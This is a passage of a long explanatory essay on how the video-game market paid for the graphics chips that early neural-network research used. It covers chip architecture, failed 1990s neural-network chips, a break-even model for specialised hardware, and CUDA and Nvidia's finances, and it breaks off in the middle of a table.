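# How video-game graphics chips subsidised early AI, and what changed when AI began to pay for its own chips

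## What does it mean to call gaming GPUs an exogenous subsidy to AI?

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large tables of numbers. Training one takes a great deal of arithmetic. Around 2010, when neural networks began to beat other methods at tasks such as recognising images, researchers did much of that arithmetic on graphics cards that Nvidia and ATI had developed for people who play video games. Gamers were a large market and kept asking for faster cards. AI researchers, a tiny group by comparison, bought the same cards at the same prices.

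Many writers have since called this a stroke of luck for AI, and some have called it a subsidy. Both descriptions are partly right.

### Why a games chip suits a neural network

In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation available for, or used in, training and running AI systems. Chip makers state speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). One operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

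Nearly all the compute in a neural network goes into multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Rella (2023), in *Close to the metal*, illustrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 numbers. Each artificial neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the 400 products and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights of all the neurons in the layer form a matrix W, so the layer computes a = f(Wx), where x is the list of pixels and f is the function. Rella draws five neurons in that layer, so even this small network needs 2,000 multiplications there for each picture. The results go into the next layer, which has its own matrix of weights, and so on until the last layer gives a score to each of the ten digits. In training, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error and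 adjusts every weight slightly, and the cycle repeats over thousands or millions of pictures.

None of those 2,000 multiplications depends on the result of another, so a machine with 2,000 multipliers could do them all in one step. Only the layers have to be computed one after another.

Drawing a three-dimensional scene is a similar job. The software breaks each object into triangles, works out where their corners fall on the screen and shades the pixels, many times a second. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), chip makers tuned their graphics processors especially to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a list of four numbers. Those matrices are far smaller than those in a neural network, but the same calculation is also repeated for thousands of independent points.

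A computer's main chip, the CPU (central processing unit), is poor at such work. It has a few powerful cores, and much of each core consists of circuitry for guessing which instruction comes next and for running varied programs full of branches. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has a great many simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compares the CPU to a motorcycle and the GPU to a truck in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang dives deep into gaming, VR, autonomous cars*. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put numbers on the contrast:

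| | CPU (Intel Xeon E5-2690v4) | GPU (Nvidia P100) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock speed | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 76.8 GB/s | 732 GB/s |
| Delay in reaching the nearest memory | 5–12 clock cycles | 80 clock cycles |

The P100 is a data-centre GPU with the same kind of layout as a gaming card. Its clock runs at about a third of the Xeon's speed and its cores wait longer for data, so it is slower on any task that has to go step by step. It is much faster on work that splits into thousands of equal pieces, though the size of its advantage is less clear than the table suggests. The figure of 28 counts the Xeon's threads, and a CPU core of that generation can also apply one instruction to several numbers at once, so the real gap in arithmetic is well below 128 to 1. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning in Remote Sensing* (2017) cites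 measured speed-ups of 8.5 to 9 times, and more with the right card and code.

Accounts differ on who named the GPU. Murphy and Jarrett (2026), in *Now You're Playing with Graphics Processing Power*, credit Nvidia, which introduced the term in 1999 to distinguish its products from mere "graphics accelerators". *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) credits Sony, which used the term for the chip in its 1994 PlayStation. Rella traces the spelled-out phrase to a 1969 graphics system.

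### Exogenous and endogenous compute

Compute is exogenous to AI when markets other than AI set its price and rate of progress, and endogenous when both depend on AI's own revenue, funding and prospects.

AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, is the usual example of exogenous compute. It won the 2012 ImageNet photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best entry. The team trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. Nvidia would almost certainly have made the GTX 580, and sold it at much the same price, even if neural networks had never existed.

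Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is endogenous, because Google would not have built it without the forecast demand for AI. Thompson and Spanuth recount that in 2013 Google estimated that three minutes of voice search per person per day would force it to double its data-centre capacity, because the speech recognition ran on neural networks. So Google paid for its own chip, which runs only neural networks, at a fixed cost of tens of millions of dollars.

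### Subsidy or spillover

Designing a chip costs the same whether one person buys it or ten million do. This fixed cost explains most of what the games market did for AI. If the design costs F and each further chip costs c to make, then n buyers have to pay c + F/n each for the maker to break even. Thompson and Spanuth put F at about $80 million for a specialised chip on the best manufacturing technology of 2018. At that figure, the design would add $8,000 to the price of each chip if 10,000 researchers were the only buyers, but only $8 if there were 10 million gamers. They estimate that bringing a new generation of chips into production costs much more, around $7 billion, which is about as much as building the factory.

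"Subsidy" fits in this sense because gamers covered the fixed costs and provided the sales volume. According to industry figures that Rella collects, the gaming-PC segment of the graphics market was worth about $18 billion in 2012. AI researchers paid the retail price of a card, and their benefit was the difference between that price and what a comparable chip would have cost if they had been its only buyers. Business Insider's *The weird way video games are paving the road to the future*, written some time after DeepMind's Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used the word in roughly this way. It said that anyone who buys a console or a new graphics card is subsidising Nvidia and its competitors, whose chips are then used for Google's AI.

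But a subsidy normally means that somebody pays more than what they receive is worth. Gamers paid for smoother and more detailed games and got them, and a Toronto laboratory that bought two cards of the same model took nothing away from anyone. An economist would call AI's gain a spillover, an unintended benefit to people outside a transaction. Thompson and Spanuth use that term for users whose chips improve because somebody else is paying for the improvement.

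The beneficiaries of a spillover do not get to decide what is made. AlexNet was too big for the memory of one GTX 580, so Krizhevsky and colleagues had to split the network across two. Nobody has promised that the benefit will continue, either. It lasts only while gamers and AI researchers want roughly the same chip and there are enough chips for both.

### From cheap cards to a "hardware fluke"

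Schmidhuber (2014) made the argument about prices in a few sentences of a long survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*. He wrote that video games were "a huge and competitive market that has driven down hardware prices", and that the resulting cards could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, added the role of chance, attributing the GPU's outsize role in AI to an "unexpected historical convergence".

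Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, built a general theory on the episode. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives, so good ideas can fail when the technology doesn't suit them. Charles Babbage never completed the programmable computer he conceived in the 1830s, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough, and others had to rediscover its main concepts a century later. According to Hooker, neural networks were held back for decades in the same way. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but their computers used CPUs, which are slow at large matrix multiplications because they move data to and from memory through a single narrow channel. Symbolic AI, which works with hand-written logical rules, suited the machines and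 programming languages of the time and got most of the attention. Chips made specially for neural networks did not last because they lacked a consumer market. Then, in the 2000s, researchers put games chips to a use that nobody had imagined for them, which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

Hardware was probably the largest obstacle, but Schmidhuber's survey gives some reason to doubt that it was the only one. Networks with many layers trained badly in the 1980s because the error signal fades away or explodes as it travels back through the layers, a problem researchers understood only in 1991. Work on better algorithms continued through the 1990s and 2000s, so Hooker's account makes the algorithms look more finished than they were. Yet Schmidhuber also reports that in 2010 plain backpropagation, by then an old method, broke the record for reading handwritten digits once it ran on a GPU.

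Nvidia's own account gives luck a smaller role. In Citadel Securities' *Nvidias Jensen Huang on AI the Next Frontier of Growth* (2025), Huang recalls that the founders wanted to create a new computing platform in 1993. The platform needed a large market, and the existing 3D graphics business was too small, so he says they had to invent the technology and the games market for it at the same time. Murphy and Jarrett quote a 2017 interview in which Huang calls games a "flywheel", because they combined very hard computing problems with very high sales and so paid for research. He was speaking with hindsight both times, and Murphy and Jarrett study the flywheel as corporate messaging that appeals to investors. His version is still compatible with Hooker's, since Nvidia may well have meant from the start to sell more than game graphics, but nothing Huang describes suggests that anybody in 1993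 was planning for neural networks.

### Games, miners and bolder versions

Rella emphasises money and markets. Early GPUs were expensive, and users could configure them but not program them. A scientist who wanted to multiply matrices on one had to represent the numbers as textures and the arithmetic as shading. Competition for gamers made the chips cheap and powerful, and scientific demand led Nvidia and ATI to release tools for general programming between 2006 and 2008. In Rella's account, cryptocurrency mining then became a second outside market with a similar effect. Mining computers race to guess a number that satisfies a puzzle, and GPUs suited the task because they can test many guesses in parallel. Bitcoin miners relied on GPUs mainly between 2011 and 2013, before moving to more specialised chips. Miners of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, used GPUs until it abolished mining in September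 2022, and accounted for as much as 35% of worldwide consumer demand for them.

For early AI, this argument is much weaker for mining than for games. Researchers had a neural network running on a GPU by 2004, before Bitcoin existed, and GPU mining was only a year or two old when AlexNet won. Much of Rella's evidence on mining also concerns prices and shortages, including resellers who hoarded cards. On that evidence, miners made GPUs more expensive for everyone else, at least in the short run, whereas games had made them cheaper.

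Rella also argues that the influence ran both ways. Cheap parallel chips made neural networks practical, but the chips would have been of little use to AI if researchers had stuck to symbolic methods, and large datasets had to exist as well. Recent technical writing mostly agrees. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says the games industry largely drove the development of GPUs, but attributes the breakthrough in deep learning to three coinciding developments, including better algorithms. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) likewise lists hardware alongside algorithms and data. Journalism has made stronger claims. Prospect's *How video games wrote the future* (2025) calls games "the driving force behind the AI revolution".

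As people now tell it, the thesis bundles three claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject another.

1. AI could not have paid for such chips itself. If it could have, games merely spared it an expense.
2. The saving was large. Someone might grant this and still think that AI companies would have paid the full price a few years later, in which case games brought the breakthrough forward but did not make it possible.
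3. The relation has since reversed. The Miami Herald's *Nvidia is losing an industry that saved it from bankruptcy* describes gamers' frustration that Nvidia now puts data-centre chips ahead of gaming cards, and NYU Tandon's *Hardcore Gamers Nurtured Nvidia and the AI Boom* links AI spending to higher hardware prices for them. "Reversed" can mean two things, however. AI buyers may now be covering the fixed costs of chips from which gamers benefit, or they may simply be outbidding gamers for scarce parts. Only the former would be a subsidy in the other direction, and what gamers are complaining about is the latter.

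## Why could AI not pay for its own chips before 2000?

In the mid-1960s, the US government was spending freely on research in response to Sputnik, and AI programs ran on some of the most expensive computers in existence. Spending on each machine used for AI then fell for about 25 years. Companies and governments built hardware for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but hardly any of it lasted, because ordinary chips were improving so quickly and few people needed specialised hardware.

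### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. By his estimate, the computers behind advanced AI and robotics programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became far cheaper in those years, but AI laboratories also spent less and less on each machine:

| Period | Typical price of a computer for AI research |
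|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 (supercomputer) |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 (minicomputer) |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 (workstation) |
| 1990s | A few thousand dollars (personal computer) |

As prices fell, laboratories bought many more machines, so more people could do AI research, but each program had about as much computing power as before. Moravec's figure of 1 MIPS is best read as an order of magnitude. By his doubling times, a dollar bought roughly 7,000 times as much computing in 1988 as in 1965, while the price of an AI computer fell only a thousandfold, so the machines should have become several times faster.

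Around 1990 the price per machine stopped falling, and further improvements all went into speed. Moravec puts personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, and a later version of his chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, reaches 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Power was doubling about once a year. AI researchers had done little to bring this about. Well before anyone trained a neural network on a graphics card, they were relying on machines that chip makers had improved for offices and homes.

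Faster computers were always available to those who could pay. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, AI research struggled along on old hardware through the 1970s while weapons laboratories kept upgrading to new supercomputers. By 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching a human brain would take about 100 million MIPS, but he did not expect anyone to use the big machines for the attempt. He saw little reason to tie up a rare $20 million asset to imitate one person when millions of real people were available at low cost. Physicists did have a reason to use such machines, because their simulations had no cheaper substitute.

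Computer chess was the main public exception. Beating a world champion brought prestige, so computer companies gave chess programmers time on their most powerful machines and paid for special chips. Moravec rates the chess chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, while the general-purpose part of the machine managed about 1,000 MIPS. IBM did not need to sell the chips because the publicity was worth the expense. Few other AI projects could offer a sponsor anything similar, though Moravec suspects that oil exploration and intelligence gathering also justified very large computers.

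### Machines for symbolic AI

The best-known AI hardware of the 1980s was built for symbolic AI, whose programmers mostly used the languages Lisp and Prolog. A Lisp program constantly checks what kind of data it is handling and reclaims memory it no longer needs, and these tasks slowed down ordinary computers. Lisp machines were single-user computers with circuits designed to do them. Symbolics and a few other companies sold the machines, mainly to research laboratories and to firms building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules. The usual explanation for the end of Lisp machines is that by the late 1980s ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money.

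The Connection Machine, which Hooker dates to 1985, was a more radical design, with up to 65,536 very simple processors in one computer. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, provided the early funding, and research laboratories bought the machines, increasingly for scientific simulations. Its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after the DARPA money ran out. Japan's Fifth Generation project, started in 1982 to build parallel computers for logic programming, was even less commercial. The Japanese government paid for it for about a decade, but industry did not adopt the research prototypes it produced.

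Hooker describes all these machines as designed for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks. That is broadly right, although Hooker's list includes the Ring Array Processor, which a group in Berkeley built to train neural networks. So AI had some money for hardware in the 1980s, but much of it went to an approach that had little use for fast matrix multiplication.

### Chips for neural networks

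Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, and with it the idea of designing chips for them. Mackie, Graf and colleagues at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, argued in *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks* that useful networks for pattern recognition would need special-purpose chips. Their designs spread the arithmetic circuits among the memory to shorten the distance data had to travel.

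The Bell Labs group spent a decade on such chips. LeCun (2019), a former member, recalls the results in *Deep Learning Hardware*. ANNA, short for Analog Neural-Network Accelerator, was built for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. It stored its weights as charges on capacitors and could do 4 billion multiply-and-add steps per second. It ran a network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, which was only about 3% of its peak speed but some 500 times faster than the best workstations, and it read handwritten zip-code digits about as accurately. AT&T came close to using ANNA and a sister chip, Net32k, for sorting mail and reading bank cheques, but dropped both in favour of software on digital signal processors (DSPs), mass-produced chips for audio, telephones and similar work. Within two years of ANNA, off-the-shelf reconfigurable chips could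 run the same kind of network equally fast.

Intel sold a neural-network chip called ETANN. Hammerstrom, in *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*, describes it as a fully analog chip with 64 outputs in each of two grids and about 10,000 weights, capable of more than 2 billion connections per second. It computed with voltages and currents instead of digital numbers, so changes in temperature or supply voltage affected its answers, and training it was awkward. Physicists at Fermilab tried it for finding particle tracks, but no large market appeared, and Mark Holler of Intel did not expect one soon. His paper *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems* compared nine neural-network chips around 1990, including ETANN, and reported that none had yet proved itself in a real application. The chips were fast but had too little memory.

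Intel replaced ETANN with a digital chip, the Ni1000, which it developed with the software company Nestor. The Office of Naval Research and ARPA, as DARPA was then called, funded the work, according to that office's *Science to Applications* (1995). The Ni1000 compared each input with up to 1,024 stored examples and picked the best match. Its backers expected it to recognise 5,000 to 10,000 handwritten characters per second, against about 30 for a scanner using a fast version of Intel's 486 processor. They also considered uses involving submarines, fingerprints and stock prices. In Hammerstrom's view, the Ni1000 was easier to use than ETANN but even more specialised, and conventional processors soon overtook it.

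Hammerstrom had founded Adaptive Solutions in 1988 with venture capital. Its CNAPS chip had 64 small digital processors that all carried out the same instruction on different numbers, much as a GPU does. At 1.2 billion multiply-and-add steps per second, it was about 1,000 times faster than the fastest workstation. In 1991 Adaptive Solutions announced a list price of $55,000 for the complete system, and Tech Monitor reported that the company was aiming at character and speech recognition, machine vision, robotics and financial forecasting. But one of its best sellers was an accelerator card for Adobe Photoshop. By 1996 desktop processors had become much faster, and Intel was about to add instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. Customers stopped buying CNAPS. SYNAPSE-1, a Siemens chip that multiplied matrices in 4×4 blocks, lost out to ordinary processors in the same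 way.

The thousandfold advantage disappeared in five years partly because customers never got a thousandfold advantage. Reading a page of text also involves moving data, cleaning up the image and checking the result, and a neural-network chip did little for those steps. By Amdahl's law, if a chip speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). In Hammerstrom's examples, a chip that does 20% of a job 1,000 times faster makes the whole job only 1.25 times faster, while a more flexible chip that does 80% of the job 20 times faster makes it about 4.2 times faster. Flexible chips also sold to more kinds of customers and came with more software, which is why DSPs and other off-the-shelf parts won.

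### When a specialised chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth modelled this race. A buyer with a fixed sum of money can buy either one specialised chip or a series of general chips over time. The specialised chip has a constant speed P_s. The first general chip has speed P_u, and general chips get faster by a fraction λ per year, so after t years the buyer's general chip has speed P_u·e^(rt), where r = ln(1 + λ).

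Over T years the specialised chip does P_s·T units of work. Adding up the work of the improving general chips over the same T years gives P_u·(e^(rT) − 1)/r. The specialised chip is the better buy if it does at least as much, and dividing both sides by P_u·T turns this into a condition on its speed-up:

P_s/P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

T is the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the buyer supplied with general ones. If each general chip lasts m years, T is m times the ratio of the two prices. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip cost the same amount κ to manufacture and carry the same percentage markup. For a general chip, the share of fixed costs is also about κ, so its full cost is 2κ. For a specialised chip with fixed cost F and N buyers, the share is F/N. Therefore

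T = m·(κ + F/N)/(2κ) = (m/2)·(1 + F/(κN))

With fewer buyers, the specialised chip costs more, T gets longer and general chips have more time to catch up.

Thompson and Spanuth put κ at $50, F at $30 million (for a design on older, cheaper manufacturing technology) and m at 4 years. Suppose 167,000 people want the chip. Each has to cover $180 of the fixed cost, so the chip costs $230 before markup, compared with $100 for a general one, and T is 4 × 2.3, or about 9.2 years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, r is 0.392 and rT is 3.6. The right-hand side of the condition is then 9.9, so the specialised chip has to be about ten times faster to be worth buying. The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

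| Speed-up over a general chip | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

They consider a tenfold speed-up realistic, based on a range of programs that ran on Google's TPU. Given Amdahl's law, that figure may be too high for the chips of the 1990s.

The two improvement rates come from quality-adjusted US government price statistics. Processor performance per dollar rose 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and only 8% in 2008–2013. Until about 2005, engineers could raise a chip's clock speed whenever they shrank its transistors, but then they ran into technical limits. For the 1990s, Thompson and Spanuth cite a measure of speed alone, which rose 52% a year from 1985 to 2005. Moravec's yearly doubling (λ = 100%) is faster still, and using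 it in the model raises the threshold for a tenfold speed-up to about 370,000 chips.

The thresholds for slow improvement need more caution. With 27,000 buyers and improvement of 8% a year, T is about 46 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. The model is more convincing on the direction of the change. It implies that a specialised chip that would have been obsolete within a few years in 1995 could stay ahead for much longer after 2008.

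### Were there enough buyers?

Reliable figures for the neural-network market of the 1990s are hard to find, but CNAPS gives some idea of its size. Its maker, Adaptive Solutions, reached what Hammerstrom calls a modest volume, even counting sales to photo editors. At eight chips per system, the company would still have had to sell about 21,000 systems to reach 167,000 chips, for a total of more than $1.1 billion at the 1991 list price. Higher volume would have lowered the price, but the technology had so few working applications that it is hard to see who the 21,000 customers would have been.

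Demand from researchers alone was far too small to pay for a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that demand for around a thousand processors would most likely not finance one. By about 2000, manufacturers were selling tens of millions of graphics chips a year, though not all were for games. Ten million is 60 times the threshold of 167,000.

These comparisons apply the costs of 2018 to the 1990s, when designing a chip was cheaper. Hammerstrom's company kept CNAPS simple enough for two engineers to do most of the circuit design and layout in a year. The model's threshold is proportional to F/κ, so a fixed cost of $3 million instead of $30 million would cut it from 167,000 chips to about 17,000. Other differences would raise the threshold. A CNAPS chip was almost an inch on each side and only 12 fitted on a wafer, so it must have cost far more to manufacture than an ordinary processor,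 whereas the model assumes equal costs. The model's basic version also leaves out the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate at $11 per line, or $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. The true threshold for 1992 could easily be several times higher or lower than 167,000, but even 17,000 chips was probably more than neural-network users would have bought.

### What else was missing

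Cheap chips alone might not have been enough. LeCun blames slow computers for only part of the decline of neural networks in the mid-1990s. A typical workstation did 10 million floating-point operations per second, and training even a simple network to read handwriting could take weeks. But large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. Researchers also had to write their own software, and many institutions were reluctant to share theirs. LeCun and Léon Bottou began a neural-network simulator in 1987, but it became open source only in 2002, when few people were interested. The field also lacked rectified linear units (a simpler function for the artificial neurons) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training), which later made it practical to train networks of a dozen layers.

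Cheque reading supports this objection. Banks had the data and a reason to pay, and by the late 1990s LeCun's team had a system that read between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States without a neural-network chip. Hammerstrom adds that the algorithms of the time did not scale well to very large networks, so ordinary processors were generally fast enough to run them, which would have left little need for a special chip.

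Some leading researchers went further and denied that AI needed faster computers at all. John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp and Moravec's doctoral adviser, thought existing machines were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls him joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec himself estimated that it would take about a million times more computing power than AI researchers had in the 1970s. His colleagues thought this was horribly pessimistic, but it now looks much more accurate than McCarthy's view.

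But some of the methods may have been missing because computers were too slow. LeCun argues that backpropagation caught on only in the late 1980s partly because it needs neurons with smooth outputs, which were impractical until workstations could do about a million multiply-and-add steps per second. Researchers whose workstations did 10 million operations per second had little reason to work out how to train a network a thousand times larger. The handwriting-recognition record that plain backpropagation set on a GPU in 2010 is further evidence for this. The shortage of data is harder to explain by slow hardware, because large collections of labelled photographs depended on the web and digital cameras, whatever chips cost.

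The break-even model explains why ordinary customers kept choosing general processors, and why a small market made that choice almost automatic as long as those processors improved by half or more every year. It does not show how much each shortage mattered, because it takes the number of buyers as given, and a cheap, fast chip in 1992 might have created its own demand by making neural networks useful. The model also assumes that every chip has to earn back its cost, which neither DARPA nor IBM's chess team required. Governments could have paid for a large neural-network computer at a loss, as they did for symbolic AI, if they had believed in it.

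Thompson and Spanuth's equations also leave out a problem that they found in interviews. Even sophisticated companies said they could not predict how much they would gain from a redesign for new hardware, or whether it would work. That uncertainty makes it hard to commission a chip, so users tend to try hardware that somebody else has already paid for and see whether it helps. This is how neural networks ended up on graphics cards.

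## What did the games market pay for?

A graphics card from the mid-1990s could not have helped train a neural network, because it could only draw textured triangles quickly. Ten years later, a card costing a few hundred dollars could run almost any program made up of many similar calculations. Chip makers had made most of the changes to make games look better. From 2006, however, Nvidia also built in features that hardly any gamers had asked for, and these needed funding too.

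### From triangles to programs

The first 3D cards had hardwired circuits for the stages of drawing, and nobody could program them. The graphics analyst Jon Peddie (2025) describes them as fixed-function pipelines in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI*. The CPU calculated where each triangle's corners belonged on the screen, and the card filled in the pixels between them using stored images called textures. Game developers wanted smooth motion, and fixed circuits gave them the most frames per second for the money.

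In 1999 Nvidia's GeForce 256 took over two more jobs from the CPU, transform and lighting. Transform places each corner of an object on the screen by multiplying its coordinates by a 4×4 matrix, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. Lighting is a similar calculation that uses the directions of the surface and the light. Developers wanted more triangles in each scene and a CPU that was free to run the rest of the game. The GeForce 256 gave them a consumer chip with circuits for matrix arithmetic, but they could change only the numbers that went into its fixed formulas.

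Games that share the same lighting formulas tend to look alike. Developers wanted their own formulas for water, skin or metal, and the GeForce 3 of 2001 let them write some as shaders, short programs that the chip runs separately for every corner or pixel. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, recorded in 2026, Huang calls the programmable pixel shader Nvidia's first step towards becoming a computing company. It was a small step, because early pixel shaders could hold only about a dozen instructions, could not loop and used low-precision numbers.

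Precision improved next. A screen needs only 256 levels each of red, green and blue, so early chips stored each colour in 8 bits. That is too coarse for a scene with both a sunlit window and a dark corner, and rounding errors add up when a shader has many steps. In 2002 and 2003 ATI and Nvidia switched their pixel shaders to floating-point numbers. Nvidia's went up to 32 bits (FP32), which gives about seven significant digits. The extra precision mattered even more for neural networks, because training changes each weight by tiny amounts. With 256 levels between 0 and 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.004, so an adjustment of 0.0001 would be lost to rounding. Huang says FP32 also drew the attention of researchers working on experimental parallel processors.

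Until 2006, GeForce chips had separate processors for the corners of triangles and for pixels. A scene full of tiny triangles kept the corner processors busy while the pixel processors sat idle, and a large flat wall left the corner processors idle instead. ATI avoided this waste in the chip it designed for Microsoft's Xbox 360 console in 2005, and Nvidia did so a year later in the GeForce 8800, which had 128 identical processors that could do either job. This let game developers get more out of the same silicon, and it also gave everyone else a large array of processors that weren't specialised for corners or pixels. Each ran at 1.35 GHz and could do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so the chip's peak speed was 128 × 1.35 billion × 2, or about 346 billion operations per second, compared with 10 million for the typical mid-1990s workstation that LeCun remembers.

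### Computing by drawing pictures

Before the GeForce 8800, scientists were already using shaders to run non-graphics calculations on GPUs by presenting them as drawing jobs. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a programmer stored both as textures, with the numbers in place of colours. The programmer then wrote a pixel shader which, for the pixel in row i and column j, read row i of A and column j of B, multiplied the numbers in pairs and added up the products. The program had the card draw a rectangle with one pixel for each number in the answer. The card ran the shader for every pixel, and the CPU read the finished image back as a matrix.

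By 2003 two research groups had used such methods to solve general problems in linear algebra faster than a CPU could. But a shader could write only to its own pixel, so it couldn't pass an intermediate result to its neighbour, and long calculations had to run as a series of separate drawings. A physicist who wanted the speed also had to learn a lot about graphics.

In 2004 Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford University released Brook, an extension of the programming language C that let programmers use graphics chips without having to think about triangles. Brook programs consisted of streams, which are long lists of similar data, and kernels, which are functions applied to every item in a stream. The Brook compiler turned the streams into textures and the kernels into shaders, but programmers were still limited by hardware designed only for drawing. Nvidia hired Buck, who went on to lead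 the development of CUDA.

CUDA came out in 2007 for the GeForce 8800 and its successors, although *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026) and many other sources date it to its announcement in 2006. Programmers write a function in C and tell the card to run it in thousands of parallel threads, each of which uses its own number to find its piece of the data. No drawing is involved, and a thread can write to any address in the card's memory.

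This required new hardware as well as software. Nvidia gave each group of eight processors 16 KB of fast memory that threads could share, which is very useful for multiplying matrices. Suppose 256 threads are calculating a block of 16×16 results. Without shared memory, each thread has to fetch its own row and column from the card's main memory. Shared memory lets the threads load a 16×16 tile of each matrix together, and 16 threads use each number they load. This cuts traffic to main memory by a factor of 16, so the processors spend much less time waiting.

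### A computer that students already owned

Nvidia put CUDA into every new GeForce, whether or not the buyer would use it, rather than keeping it for expensive professional cards. Huang explains on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers choose a platform based on how many machines can run their software, and that GeForce was already selling in the millions each year. Nvidia also taught classes at universities and helped produce textbooks. Nvidia's *Results of Operations and Financial Condition* (2007) announces one of the first courses, on parallel computing, at the University of Illinois. Less than two years later, more than 100 universities taught CUDA and over 25,000 developers used it, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2009), its annual report to the US securities regulator.

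Specialised hardware had never been so easy to get. Hammerstrom's CNAPS system cost $55,000 in 1991. In 2008, a student could try CUDA on the graphics card already in their gaming PC, and could still use the card for games if the experiment failed. Huang recalls that many researchers were gamers who built their own PCs, and that university laboratories assembled clusters from the same parts. Programs that worked on a cheap card also ran on Nvidia's professional cards, so researchers could expand later without starting again.

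This removed much of the uncertainty that Thompson and Spanuth's interviewees complained about, because with CUDA, finding out whether a redesign would be worthwhile cost very little.

### Where the money came from

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2008 covers most of 2007. Its revenue grew from about $375 million in fiscal 2000 to $2.4 billion in fiscal 2006 and $5.0 billion in fiscal 2016.

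Games supplied much of Nvidia's revenue, though its reporting segments did not separate games from other uses. In fiscal 2011 the GPU segment, which consisted mainly of GeForce products, brought in $2.52 billion, or 71% of revenue, according to Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2011 Form 10-K* (2011). But the segment also included chipsets and graphics for ordinary office PCs. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2016) attributes about 75% of fiscal 2016 revenue to PC products, and about 85% of that to GPUs for gaming and professional graphics. Gaming and professional graphics together therefore made up roughly 64% of revenue, compared with about 53% two years earlier. Games alone probably accounted for somewhat more than half of fiscal 2016 revenue.

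Nvidia spent about $856 million on research and development in fiscal 2009, a quarter of its revenue, and over $1.3 billion a year in fiscal 2014–2016. Professional customers could not have covered this. In fiscal 2010 the whole professional division, which sold both workstation graphics and scientific computing cards, took in $510 million, and Nvidia spent about $908 million on research and development. The division did earn higher margins than the rest of the company, so engineers and film studios contributed a larger share of profits than of revenue.

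Nvidia spread its research costs over a large number of chips. It had sold more than a billion GeForce chips in 12 years, according to its *2011 annual report* (2011), an average of about 83 million a year. At that rate, the research bill for fiscal 2009 comes to about $10 per chip. If the 25,000 CUDA developers had paid the whole bill, each would have owed $34,000 for that year. Both figures overstate what a GPU cost to develop, because some of the money went into phone chips and other products, but this does not affect the ratio between them.

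### What did CUDA cost?

Huang says CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50% when its gross margin was 35%, and that gamers would not pay extra for it. On those figures, the cost of making a product that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50, leaving almost nothing for research. He also says that the company's market value fell from about $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion, and that it took a decade to make CUDA affordable. Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* reports that he had led Nvidia since he co-founded it in 1993 and resigned in November 2026, so he was describing his own decision, nearly 20 years later.

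The published accounts support some of this. The last column of the table adds back Nvidia's charges for a defect, unrelated to CUDA, in the packaging of some laptop chips.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Net profit | Gross margin | Gross margin without defect charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $3.07 billion | $449 million | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| 2008 | $4.10 billion | $798 million | 45.6% | 45.6% |
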